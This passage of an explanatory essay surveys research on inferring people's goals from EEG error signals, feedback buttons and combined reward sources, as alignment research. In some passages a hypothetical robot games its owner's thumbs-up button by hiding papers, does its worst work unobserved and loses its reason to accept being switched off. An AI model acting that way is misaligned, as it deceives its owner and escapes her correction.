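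*Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing* (Hoy, Steiner and Knight, 2021) describes an experiment designed to separate bad outcomes from surprising ones. Thirty-two people watched lights move around a circle and pressed a button when they thought the lights would complete it. The margin for error was wide in easy blocks, where people succeeded about 83% of the time, and narrow in hard blocks, where they succeeded about 18% of the time. Failure was therefore surprising in the easy blocks, and success in the hard ones.

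When Hoy and colleagues analysed good and bad outcomes together, the early response seemed to track the signed error. When they analysed the outcomes separately, they found two overlapping responses. After bad outcomes, a bigger surprise deepened the dip at the front of the head. After good outcomes, a bigger surprise increased a slower, positive wave centred further back. Each response tracked the size of the surprise, but they pointed in opposite directions, so together they looked like a single signed signal.

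The two responses differ in location and rhythm, so a decoder that uses the whole recording might distinguish pleasant surprises from unpleasant ones. A decoder that uses only the dip is less promising, because other experiments have also found the dip after unexpected rewards. Hoy and colleagues think it occurs when an outcome shows that people need to change what they are doing.

Delayed feedback is a further complication. *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* (2026) reports that unexpected feedback made the response more negative when the feedback was immediate, but not when it was delayed. If a woman's robot hides papers in a drawer in the morning and she finds them that evening, she might not produce the response that the decoder was trained to detect.

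### A bad choice or a clumsy movement

Even if a brain response always meant disapproval, it wouldn't show what the owner disapproved of. If the robot drops a cup on its way to the right cupboard, she may be annoyed that the cup broke but still want cups in that cupboard.

*Distinct Neural Signatures of Outcome Monitoring After Selection and Execution Errors* (Mushtaq, McDougle and colleagues, 2022) compared brain responses to bad choices and badly executed movements. It analysed data from 29 people who chose between three targets on a screen by sliding a pen across a tablet. A target turned green if it gave a reward, red if the person hit it but got nothing, and yellow if the movement missed. Red therefore suggested that the choice was bad, while yellow suggested that the movement was. People couldn't see their hands, and the researchers secretly adjusted where the movements appeared to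 land, so that every target gave a reward 40% of the time but some were missed more often than others.

People switched to another target after 66% of bad choices but only 42% of misses. Misses produced the largest dip, although the researchers had expected a smaller one because people seemed to treat misses as less informative about which target was best.

People with a larger dip after bad choices than after rewards also tended to switch more after bad choices, with a correlation of 0.48 (0.39 without one unusual participant). For misses, the correlation was only 0.07. A robot that treated the largest responses as the strongest evidence of a wrong goal would be most likely to give up on the right cupboard after dropping a cup.

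Two other parts of the EEG were related to whether people switched after a miss, so a decoder might be able to separate the two kinds of error. But the participants were reacting to their own choices and movements. Mushtaq and colleagues suggest that misses produced a larger dip because people felt they could correct their aim. The owner of a clumsy robot doesn't control its arm, so her brain may respond differently.

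### What is rewarding and what a person wants

If a better decoder could measure how strongly the owner's reward system would respond to each outcome, a robot could rank outcomes by that response. Heroin would probably be near the top of the list, because it would produce a very strong response in most people's brains. But someone who has never taken heroin and never wants to isn't mistaken about her own preferences.

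Some reinforcement learning programs have two parts, a "critic" that estimates how good things are and an "actor" that chooses what to do. The critic's estimates train the actor. Many neuroscientists compare the brain's dopamine system to a critic. If the comparison is right, a person's avoidance of heroin is partly a habit that her actor has learned over her lifetime, and a robot that measured only the critic would miss that habit.

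One reply is that the critic also evaluates plans. When she considers taking heroin, she may think of withdrawal and debt, and her critic may respond very negatively. Her brain's evaluation would then agree with what she wants, as long as the robot measured it while she was thinking about the whole plan and not while she was experiencing the drug. The designer can't tell from the brain recording which moment should count, so he has to decide that himself. If she became addicted, her evaluation of the plan might change, and he would also have to decide whether to trust the earlier evaluation or the later one.

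Less dramatic cases are more likely at home. Suppose the owner has asked her robot to keep her phone in another room while she works. She may still enjoy the interruption every time it brings her the phone. A robot that maximised her reward response would keep bringing it, even though she wouldn't endorse this after thinking it over.

Hoy and colleagues found a different kind of gap between brain responses and considered judgements. On 12% of trials, participants got neutral feedback that didn't show whether they had succeeded. Their brains responded differently to this feedback in easy and hard blocks, presumably because they expected to succeed in the easy blocks and fail in the hard ones. But in a survey afterwards, their interpretations of the neutral feedback didn't differ between easy and hard blocks. Hoy and colleagues see this as support for the idea that the response comes from a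 habitual learning process that bypasses conscious understanding. If so, a decoder could decode the response correctly and still misrepresent the judgement a person would give.

niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, an essay that collects arguments on both sides, doubts that the brain keeps its ultimate values in a form that a machine could use, separate from habits and from things people want only as a means to something else. To learn what the owner endorses, a designer would probably ask her, or look at what she chooses after she has had time to think. Both of these are familiar information sources.

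### Labels borrowed from familiar sources

Training a decoder also relies on familiar sources of information about goals, because the designer has to label the recordings it learns from. The designer could ask people to press a thumbs-down button, or give them a task with clear instructions and label every departure from the instructions as an error. The decoder's output therefore depends on how the designer interpreted the button presses or instructions.

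Suppose the owner in the earlier example presses thumbs down after 80% of the events she disapproves of, and after 20% of the merely unexpected ones because they startle her. Over 1,000 events, she presses it 40 times in disapproval and 30 times in surprise. Now suppose a decoder can predict every press from her EEG. Measured against her presses, it is 100% accurate, but she disapproved of only 40 of the 70 events it labels "bad", or 57%. It also misses the 10 events she disapproved of but didn't press the button for.

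The decoder could be more accurate than its labels if her brain responded differently to the two kinds of event. It might then learn that one pattern comes before a press 80% of the time and the other pattern 20% of the time. But to call the first pattern "disapproval", the designer has to assume that people press more often when they disapprove than when they are startled. That assumption is reasonable for thumbs-down buttons, and it plays the same role as the assumption that β is positive.

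Labels taken from instructions can fail in a different way. In the game where a cart has to catch a falling egg, the designer decides that a missed egg is an error, so a viewer who wanted the cart to miss would get the same labels as everyone else. Harada and Oseki's preference labels had a similar problem.

A program could avoid borrowed labels by sorting unlabeled recordings into groups by similarity, and it might find two distinct responses to the robot's actions. But someone would still have to compare the groups with something else, such as what the owner said or did at the time, to learn which group meant disapproval, if either did.

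Another option is to use events that almost everyone dislikes, such as a mild electric shock. The designer then doesn't need to ask anyone for a judgement, but has to assume that a brain responds to misplaced papers the same way it responds to a shock.

Assigning goals to participants, as in a planted-goal test, seems better than either. The designer could pay half of them when the papers stay on the table and the other half when the robot clears them away. Everyone would see the same movements, but what was good for one group would be bad for the other, so a decoder couldn't succeed just by recognising a particular movement. As in Hoy and colleagues' experiment, the robot should usually succeed in some blocks and usually fail in others. If good and bad outcomes were equally surprising overall, a decoder that detected only surprise would do no better than chance. The robot should also sometimes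 drop things while pursuing the right goal, so that the test separates bad choices from clumsy movements.

This design still assumes that participants adopt the goals they are paid for. The designer can check this by letting them take over the controls and seeing what they do, which is easier than checking what a button press means. The design also trains the decoder on something closer to what he wants to know. He would then have to test whether the decoder works for goals that people already have.

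### Brain data as a source for AI alignment

Some people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) have suggested using data from brain-computer interfaces, which send recordings of brain activity to a computer.

One argument for recording people's brain signals is that it produces far more data than typing does. Someone typing 40 words a minute writes about 1,200 words in half an hour. In the same time, an EEG cap with 32 electrodes, each taking 256 readings per second, would produce almost 15 million numbers. Most of them would be noise or unrelated to the question the person was answering, so a useful comparison would require researchers to measure how much meaningful data each method produces.

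The other argument is that brain data might improve the quality of feedback by showing something about how a person reached her written answer, such as whether she noticed a detail or hesitated over it. Proponents hope that an AI system trained to match both the written answers and the brain data would be less likely to give the right answers for reasons no person would have. An interface might also record several reactions at once, such as amusement, disgust and embarrassment, which few people could rate separately while watching a robot work. And brain data might rule out some of the many reward functions that fit a person's behaviour equally well.

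These proposals all need "grounding", their proponents' term for establishing that a pattern of brain activity corresponds to, say, disgust rather than surprise. The obvious method is to show people disgusting things and ask how they feel, but this brings back the problem of borrowing labels from self-reports. It is also unclear whether the result would be much better than asking people for a rating from 1 to 10.

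Better recordings would help with some of these difficulties. In the dissertation *Electrophysiological Signatures of Reward, Surprise, and Conflict in the Human Brain*, Hoy (2021) analysed recordings from electrodes inside people's brains. Many sites tracked either the signed error or the amount of surprise, and some tracked both. An implant might distinguish disappointment from surprise more reliably than a cap can. But few people would have surgery to give a robot better feedback, and a cleaner measurement of disappointment wouldn't show which disappointments a person endorses.

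niplav's main objection is that an interface only makes people faster. Someone with a keyboard can already rate an AI system's behaviour or inspect its reasoning. If an interface makes her twice as fast and the system then becomes twice as fast too, the advantage is gone. niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment research, expects work on interfaces to do some good but thinks that other approaches are more promising.

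The objection is strong against interfaces that people use deliberately in place of typing. It is weaker against involuntary signals, because someone can't type a reaction she doesn't know she had. If such reactions were good evidence of what she wanted, they would add something that a faster keyboard couldn't. So far there is little reason to think that an ErrP is good evidence of what she wanted, at least without a lot of other information about what she saw and expected.

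More information about people can also make an AI system worse if the system misinterprets it. A robot that is unsure about its owner's goals has a reason to let her switch it off, because her decision is evidence of what she wants. If it had enough data to predict her decisions with confidence, it would learn nothing from them and lose that reason. This would do no harm if the robot had understood her goals correctly, but when a program misinterprets its data, more data can make it confidently wrong, as happened after five presses of the thumbs-up button.

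A robot that *maximises* a brain signal can exploit it, much as the robot that hid papers in a drawer exploited the thumbs-up button. It could do its worst work while its owner is out of the room, and more accurate decoding would help it learn which mistakes she doesn't notice. Anyone proposing to use brain data therefore needs to specify how the system will learn from it and explain why more data should make the system safer.

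### Signals that people don't choose to send

People can't easily produce or suppress an ErrP on purpose, which makes it harder to fake than a thumbs up. An owner may press a button to be polite or to seem patient. But she can still affect an ErrP recording by looking away, clenching her jaw or thinking about something else.

Because she can't control an ErrP, she also can't use it to tell the robot anything. When she presses a button, she decides what the press means. She can hold back a thumbs down because the robot is new to the task, or explain afterwards that she pressed the wrong button. She can't hold back an ErrP to make allowance for a beginner, and she can't take it back if she didn't know it had happened.

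Suppose a woman's elderly father lives with her, and a robot helps him eat. He is slow and often spills his food, and her brain responds to every spill. She has decided to be patient and would never press a button to complain about him. The robot could detect her irritation perfectly and conclude that it should feed him faster, or in another room. Her decision not to complain is better evidence of how she wants the robot to treat him than the responses she couldn't help.

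## Combining sources and letting the interpretation change

A robot whose owner presses buttons, gives instructions and wears an EEG cap could learn from all three, and one source may resolve an ambiguity that another can't. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves more generally that if each of two sources can rule out reward functions that the other can't, the two together leave fewer possibilities than either alone. The gain may be small if the person stays in one environment, because most sources then seem to leave similar ambiguities. Watching her in several environments could help more.

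The proof assumes that the designer has interpreted both sources correctly. If either interpretation is wrong, adding a source can make the robot more confident without making it more accurate.

### Agreement and conflict between sources

The usual way to combine sources is to multiply their likelihoods. Suppose a robot clears a table, papers included, and its owner presses thumbs up, smiles and shows no error response in her EEG. Each signal is three times as likely if she wanted the table clear as if she wanted the papers left alone. (The numbers in this and the worked examples below are invented.) Multiplying gives odds of 27 to 1, or 96%, that she wanted the table clear.

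Multiplication is correct only if the signals are independent once we know her goal, but the program multiplies them regardless and gets 96%. If all three signals come from one glance at a tidy room, the smile and the EEG add nothing to the press, and the probability should be 75%. If she hadn't yet noticed that the papers were gone, the signals are not evidence about the papers, and the probability should be 50%.

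Sources can also conflict, a problem that Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) study in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, which is healthy, but she nearly always eats cake. She may say this only to impress her friends, or she may really want to eat better but give in to temptation. If one program infers her preference only from her words and another only from her habits, they will reach opposite conclusions with high confidence, and at least one of them will be wrong.

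Suppose a program multiplies the two likelihoods and also considers a third possibility, that she wants pasta:

| What Alice wants | Probability of her words | Probability of her habits | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 21% |
| Cake | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 21% |
| Pasta | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 58% |

The program makes pasta, which she has neither asked for nor chosen, because at least one source almost rules out each of the other options. If the three goals start out equally likely, the evidence as a whole had a probability of only 0.14%, compared with 27% if both sources had favoured the same dish. This low probability is a warning, but rescaling the products to add up to 100% hides it.

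Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a robot to become less certain when its sources conflict, but to stay certain enough to do something useful. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts with two reward functions, one from each source:

1. Pick a proportion at random, such as 70%.
2. Simulate a set of behaviours, 70% of them from an agent that follows the first reward function and 30% from an agent that follows the second.
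3. Find a single reward function that would produce this mixture on average.
4. Repeat with other proportions to get a range of possible reward functions.

Adding the two reward functions would be simpler, but the robot might then choose an action that it wouldn't choose under either one alone. Suppose one rewards clearing the cups and the other rewards clearing the plates, and the robot has time for one trip. It can carry all the cups, carry all the plates, or sweep most of both into a box along with the papers. The robot would leave the papers alone if it followed either reward function, but following the sum would lead it to use the box and take the papers too.

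MIRD guarantees that, whichever reward function in the range the robot follows, the person will on average be at least as well off as if the robot had followed the worse of the two originals. This guarantee is weak if both originals are bad.

The researchers tested several methods in a simulated kitchen, where an agent could turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. No step could be undone, and the agent tried to avoid steps that would prevent it from pursuing a goal it still considered possible. If one source indicated a preference for cake and the other for toast, the agent should therefore make dough and stop. Adding the reward functions always led to toast when the reward for toast was larger. MIRD and a variant called MIRD-IF were the least likely to favor the goal with the larger reward, although the agent sometimes did nothing under either method.

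MIRD and MIRD-IF behave differently when sources agree. In another test, one source gave a high reward to cake, the other gave a high reward to toast, and both gave a small reward to pasta. MIRD made dough, which ruled out pasta, because an agent following either source would never have chosen pasta. MIRD-IF allows for each source being right about some dishes and wrong about others. It therefore allowed for both high rewards being mistakes and saved the flour, so pasta was still possible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off. The more a robot relies on what its sources agree about, the less protection it has if they share a mistake, as the press, the smile and the EEG did.

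The researchers tested all of this in one tiny kitchen, with reward functions they mostly wrote by hand. They also suggest, but did not test, that a robot could use its uncertainty to ask better questions. If Alice says she wants the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, an assistant should also consider flights between the two in length and price, and check with her before booking.

### A learner that doubts the button

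When sources conflict, MIRD spreads probability over several possible goals, but it doesn't identify which source it has misinterpreted. A program can do that if it infers both the goal and how to interpret each source.

Suppose a robot clears the plates from a table and leaves the papers. Its owner wants either the papers left alone (goal 1) or the whole table cleared (goal 2), and the robot's program gives each goal a 50% probability. The program also gives an 80% probability that her feedback button is informative, meaning that she presses it 90% of the time under goal 1 and 10% of the time under goal 2. If the button is uninformative, she presses it half the time under either goal. She presses the button, then moves the papers to a shelf herself. That correction is nine times as likely under goal 2 as under goal 1.

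To include its doubt about the button, the program applies Bayes' rule to four possibilities instead of two:

| The button | Goal | At the start | After the press | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 1 | 40% | 72% | 29.5% |
| Informative | 2 | 40% | 8% | 29.5% |
| Uninformative | 1 | 10% | 10% | 4.1% |
| Uninformative | 2 | 10% | 10% | 36.9% |

The program ends up assigning goal 2 a probability of 66%, and its probability that the button is uninformative rises from 20% to 41%. If that second probability had started at 0%, the program's probability for goal 1 would rise to 90% after the press and return to 50% after the correction, and the program would learn nothing about the button.

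The difference grows if she presses the button again after a similar job. The program that was certain about the button returns to 90% for goal 1, but the one that was uncertain about it goes only to 57%.

However, the 66% depends on assuming that the correction is completely reliable. If the program assumed the correction was as likely to be uninformative as the button, it would give each goal a 50% probability and each source a 34% probability of being uninformative. The conflict shows that something is wrong, but the designer's other assumptions determine which source the program treats as unreliable. The program also considers only two interpretations of the button, and both are wrong if people press it to encourage a robot that hasn't finished.

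### Signals chosen to be understood

One response, which John Wentworth proposes in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*, is to give the program a better model of why people send signals. His "communication prior" is the assumption that a person chose her message so that the listener would work out what she meant.

He explains it with a word game. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and Bob has to guess which. She can send one of three messages, and Bob knows what they are. He starts with the literal meaning, then asks which message Alice would have chosen for each object:

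| Message | Literal reading | After one update |
|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | Circle | Circle |
| "My object is red" | Triangle or circle, 50% each | Triangle |
| "This is not a pipe" | Any of the three, 33% each | Square |

"My object is red" can't mean the circle, because "My object is round" would have told Bob that with certainty. "This is not a pipe" is true of everything, but Alice had a better message for both the triangle and the circle, so it must mean the square. The rule for each update is

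P_new(goal | message) ∝ P(message is the best choice | goal) × P_literal(goal | message)

The best choice is the message that would make a listener with Bob's previous reading most confident of the right answer. Bob can apply the rule again to his new reading, assuming Alice anticipated it, and repeat until the answers stop changing. In this game, the second update gives the same answers as the first.

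A robot could interpret its owner in the same way. If she says "put the cups away" when she could just as easily have said "clear the table", she probably wants the robot to leave the papers on the table.

The rule works perfectly only if Alice and Bob make the same assumptions about each other. If Alice has the circle and says "My object is red" without thinking, Bob will be certain that she has the triangle, while a literal listener would still give the circle a 50% chance. Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot had the same weakness. Because people don't think through many layers of implication, Wentworth would replace the ideal Alice with a rough model of how people choose their words.

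He doesn't claim that this solves the main problems of aligning AI, since the program still needs a reasonable model of people and some way to identify their values. But he thinks the approach tolerates error, because a program whose starting model is close enough to the truth can use people's messages to correct it. The program could even treat its own code as a message from its programmers, and recognise a bug as something they didn't mean. A drawback raised in the discussion below his essay is that a program that can override everything has no fixed assumptions to rely on if it starts too far from the truth. Nobody has measured how accurate the starting model needs to be.

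### Feedback with a meaning that can change

Abram Demski, whose research agenda compared learning correct behaviour to learning a language, objects to building in a model of communication from the start because, he argues, the system could never get beyond it. He agrees that a system needs to understand that people are trying to tell it something, and admits that his own proposal lacks this. But he would rather first work out how a system could learn at every level, then teach it about communication along with everything else.

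People can give feedback at different levels of abstraction. A thumbs up is feedback about what the robot did. "I only pressed that to be polite" is feedback about how to interpret a thumbs up. "Don't draw conclusions about me from a single remark" is feedback about how to learn interpretations. Demski's *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* assumes that feedback can be wrong at all of these levels. It therefore calls for uncertain feedback, which lets people include how sure they are, and for reinterpretable feedback, which lets the system later revise what it took the feedback to mean. Uncertainty alone isn't enough because people make systematic mistakes, which a system has to understand before it can undo them.

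Demski also wants people to be able to criticise the system's reasoning as well as its results. For example, the owner of the robot that hid papers in a drawer could tell it directly that it is wrong to treat her button presses as all she cares about.

That is hard to do with ordinary Bayesian methods. Suppose a program assigns 40% probability to a bad theory about its owner, 30% to a slightly reworded copy of that theory, and 30% to a good one. If she tells it to delete the bad theory, the other two rise to 50% each, so her criticism has made the copy more likely. The program needs to generalise from the theory she rejected to others like it, and the rule it uses to generalise may need criticism too.

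Demski's first formal attempt builds on the quantilizer, a program that avoids relying fully on its estimate of what is good. A quantilizer needs a way to rank options, a source of fairly safe options and a percentage. If the percentage is 1%, it picks at random from the top-ranked 1% of options from that source. If one in 100,000 options from the source would be a disaster, then at most one in 1,000 of the top 1% would be, however bad the ranking is.

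The ranking, the safe options and the percentage could all be wrong, so in Demski's recursive version other quantilizers choose them, and further quantilizers choose the inputs to those. Each quantilizer produces a bundle that contains a ranking, a source of safe options, a percentage and an output, such as a plan. The next quantilizer takes its ranking, source of safe options and percentage from three such bundles. Demski looks for a mix of bundles that stays the same when the process runs again, so that adding levels would change nothing. People's feedback changes the system's beliefs about which bundles to start with.

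Demski concedes that this attempt lacks reinterpretable feedback, which he considers its most significant problem. A fixed rule turns each piece of feedback into a permanent change in the system's beliefs. If the system later learns that its owner often presses the button to be polite, it doesn't reconsider her earlier presses. The small program in the example above does, though it can choose between only two readings. Demski's other main worry is that a harmful starting bundle could introduce subtle errors into later ones and then disappear, leaving nothing for people to criticise. The method would also take an enormous amount of computation.

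### Whether good enough is enough

Rohin Shah, one of Krasheninnikov's coauthors, doubts that an AI system needs to learn at every level. He thinks an interpretation may be good enough if it leads to good outcomes, even if it misses some of what people mean. A system with a reasonable idea of what being helpful means would probably be fine. He suspects that the Boltzmann formula has succeeded simply because it treats feedback as uncertain.

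He also questions whether people could provide the feedback Demski wants. People thinking about abstract questions often overlook things that would be obvious to them in a concrete case. An owner can say whether she wanted her papers moved, but her advice about how a robot should learn to interpret advice may be poor. Demski accepts that people can give explicit feedback at only a few levels, and answers that lessons from one level should carry over to others. But this won't help if the lessons are bad.

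Shah's position is more practical, but whether it works depends on which mistakes an interpretation makes. Hong and colleagues' bound supports him, since under their conditions a slightly wrong model of people leads to a slightly wrong goal. Skalse and Abate's kitchen bonus example counts against him, because a tiny mistake about the discount rate led to serious errors. A designer who relies on a good-enough interpretation therefore needs to test it on people's goals and have some way to notice when it stops working. A rising probability that a button is uninformative could serve as a simple alarm.

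In *Goodhart*, Steiner questions an assumption behind most of this debate, that there is a single right answer about what someone wants. Even if we knew everything about Alice's brain, we might still be able to describe her either as wanting toast and giving in to cake, or as wanting cake and liking to sound healthy. Steiner thinks an AI system should choose between such descriptions by learning how people want to be understood. He acknowledges that this is circular, because the system has to interpret Alice to find out how she wants it to interpret her.

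### Learning the interpretation from data

Researchers have also tried training a program to learn an interpretation instead of choosing one themselves. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A program that allows only for random mistakes can't infer that she underestimated the work. A program that assumes she overvalues immediate rewards may conclude that she enjoys writing late at night.

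In one study, researchers trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans. Given a map and a reward function, the network predicts what the person will do, and the program can then search for the reward function that best explains the person's actions. The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around small grids. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged risks.

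Any reward function can explain any behaviour if the planner is free to vary, so the researchers had to keep some assumptions. They assumed that each demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps, and that either the program is given the demonstrator's rewards on some of the maps or the demonstrator is close to optimal. When assuming near-optimality, they first trained the network to plan like an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

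Both methods did better on average than the same kind of network with a fixed assumption about the demonstrator's behaviour. Agents that used the inferred rewards obtained 90% of the maximum reward when the program was given some of the demonstrator's rewards, and 86% when it assumed near-optimal behaviour. They obtained 80% when it assumed Boltzmann-rational behaviour and 67% when it assumed optimal behaviour.

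Shah and Gundotra's group nevertheless conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning calculation achieved 98%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. The group's full results are more mixed. The exact calculation also did well with most of the biased demonstrators, but it achieved only 9% with some that chose their actions more randomly, and it averaged 72%. Learning was worth the network's inaccuracy when the exact method relied on a wrong assumption about how random people were.

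Their results also include a striking case of good predictions with bad inferences. These figures are for the optimal demonstrator:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly on new maps | Reward obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 26% | 98% |
| Learned planner that starts close to optimal | 64% | 89% |
| Learned planner with no such start | 72% | 3% |

Actions are hard to predict because several moves are often equally good. The method that predicted them best still learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. Without the assumption that she was competent, the data did not rule out wrong combinations of planner and rewards, so the network could settle on one.

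Later work has mostly replaced the general-purpose network with more specific models of the mistakes people make. A known bias can even make it easier to infer what someone wants. *Human irrationality* describes someone who can reach either of two rewards only by passing close to a hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers.

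A person may also be wrong about what her actions do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a method by Gong and Zhang that infers both her beliefs about what her actions do and her reward function. Any such method still requires an assumption about how she acts on her beliefs.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, consider people who overlook things. If a driver crosses a patch of ice because she didn't notice it, a standard program may infer that she doesn't mind the risk. In their model, drivers pay attention to an object if it matters enough to their plans, but they also have habits of noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object. The program estimated these habits from 125 trips by each of 1,000 simulated drivers. It was fairly accurate about a habit of ignoring traffic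 cones but less accurate about ignoring parked cars, because hitting a parked car is so bad that most drivers notice one anyway. To estimate the habits, the program had to be given the rewards, and the researchers chose the list of possible habits by hand.

People also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that a program can't infer all of someone's preferences just from knowing that her choices improve over time, because she may stop revealing how she ranks the options she has given up. If she chooses according to the Boltzmann formula while she learns, the program can limit its error to an amount that depends on how often she has been in each situation. But she would need to know the value of every option to follow that formula exactly, and a learner doesn't know this yet.

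Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β vary from one comparison to the next. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a known bias influenced the person's choice. The program then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

where t is the level of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a choice that has a 20% probability of bias gets a β of 0.95, and a choice that has an 80% probability gets 0.05.

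They tested this on questions that tend to mislead people, using simulated labels that marked the biased answer as better three times out of four. A model trained with a fixed β learned from the majority and gave the right answer only 1.8% of the time. A model trained with the judge gave it 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any training. At the weights above, one sound label counts for 0.95 and outweighs three biased labels, which count for 0.15 in total.

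The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each kind of bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds it recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds where it did little better than chance. The method can reduce the weight of a person's choice, but it can't treat the choice as evidence for the opposite, because β never falls below 0. The method also suits questions with a right answer. For Alice's cake, the judge would have to decide whether she was being irrational or just likes cake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say they prefer.

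### Signals that nobody sends

The communication prior doesn't apply to an ErrP, because no one chooses to produce one. A robot can consider why its owner said "put the cups away" instead of "clear the table". But if it also considered why she produced an ErrP instead of some clearer response, it would be looking for a meaning she never intended.

A program can reinterpret a signal even when nobody is communicating. Suppose a robot unexpectedly files its owner's papers, and the decoder detects an ErrP. The program starts with two equally likely interpretations of her ErrPs. Under the first, they follow disapproval and occur after 70% of the actions she dislikes and 10% of those she likes. Under the second, they follow surprise and occur after 60% of unexpected actions, whether she likes them or not. The program also starts with a 50% probability that she wanted the papers filed.

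After the ErrP, the probability that she wanted the papers left where they were is 65%, and the probability that she wanted them filed is 35%. Then she says "oh, good, you've filed them", which she is nine times as likely to say if she wanted them filed. This raises the probability that she wanted them filed to 83%, and the probability that her ErrPs follow surprise from 60% to 79%. The next time the robot surprises her, it will put less weight on her ErrP.

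Demski's reinterpretable feedback can therefore include EEG, but the correction has to come from another source. His uncertain feedback is harder to apply because a person can't indicate through an ErrP how sure she is. A decoder can estimate the probability that an ErrP occurred, but that doesn't measure her confidence in her own judgment.

A program could also learn to interpret EEG from data that includes some cases where the person's goal is already known, which is one of the two options in the 2019 study. A planted-goal test would provide such cases. Without them, the program would need labels from buttons or words, and any mistakes in how the designer interpreted those would affect how it interprets EEG. The study's other option, assuming that the person is close to optimal, wouldn't work for EEG because a brain response isn't an attempt to achieve anything.

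Shah's view that a roughly right interpretation is enough could also hold for EEG. But designers can draw on a lifetime of experience to notice when an interpretation of a button press looks wrong. Nobody has that experience with ErrPs, so a bad interpretation could go unnoticed for longer unless the robot also has other evidence of what its owner wants.
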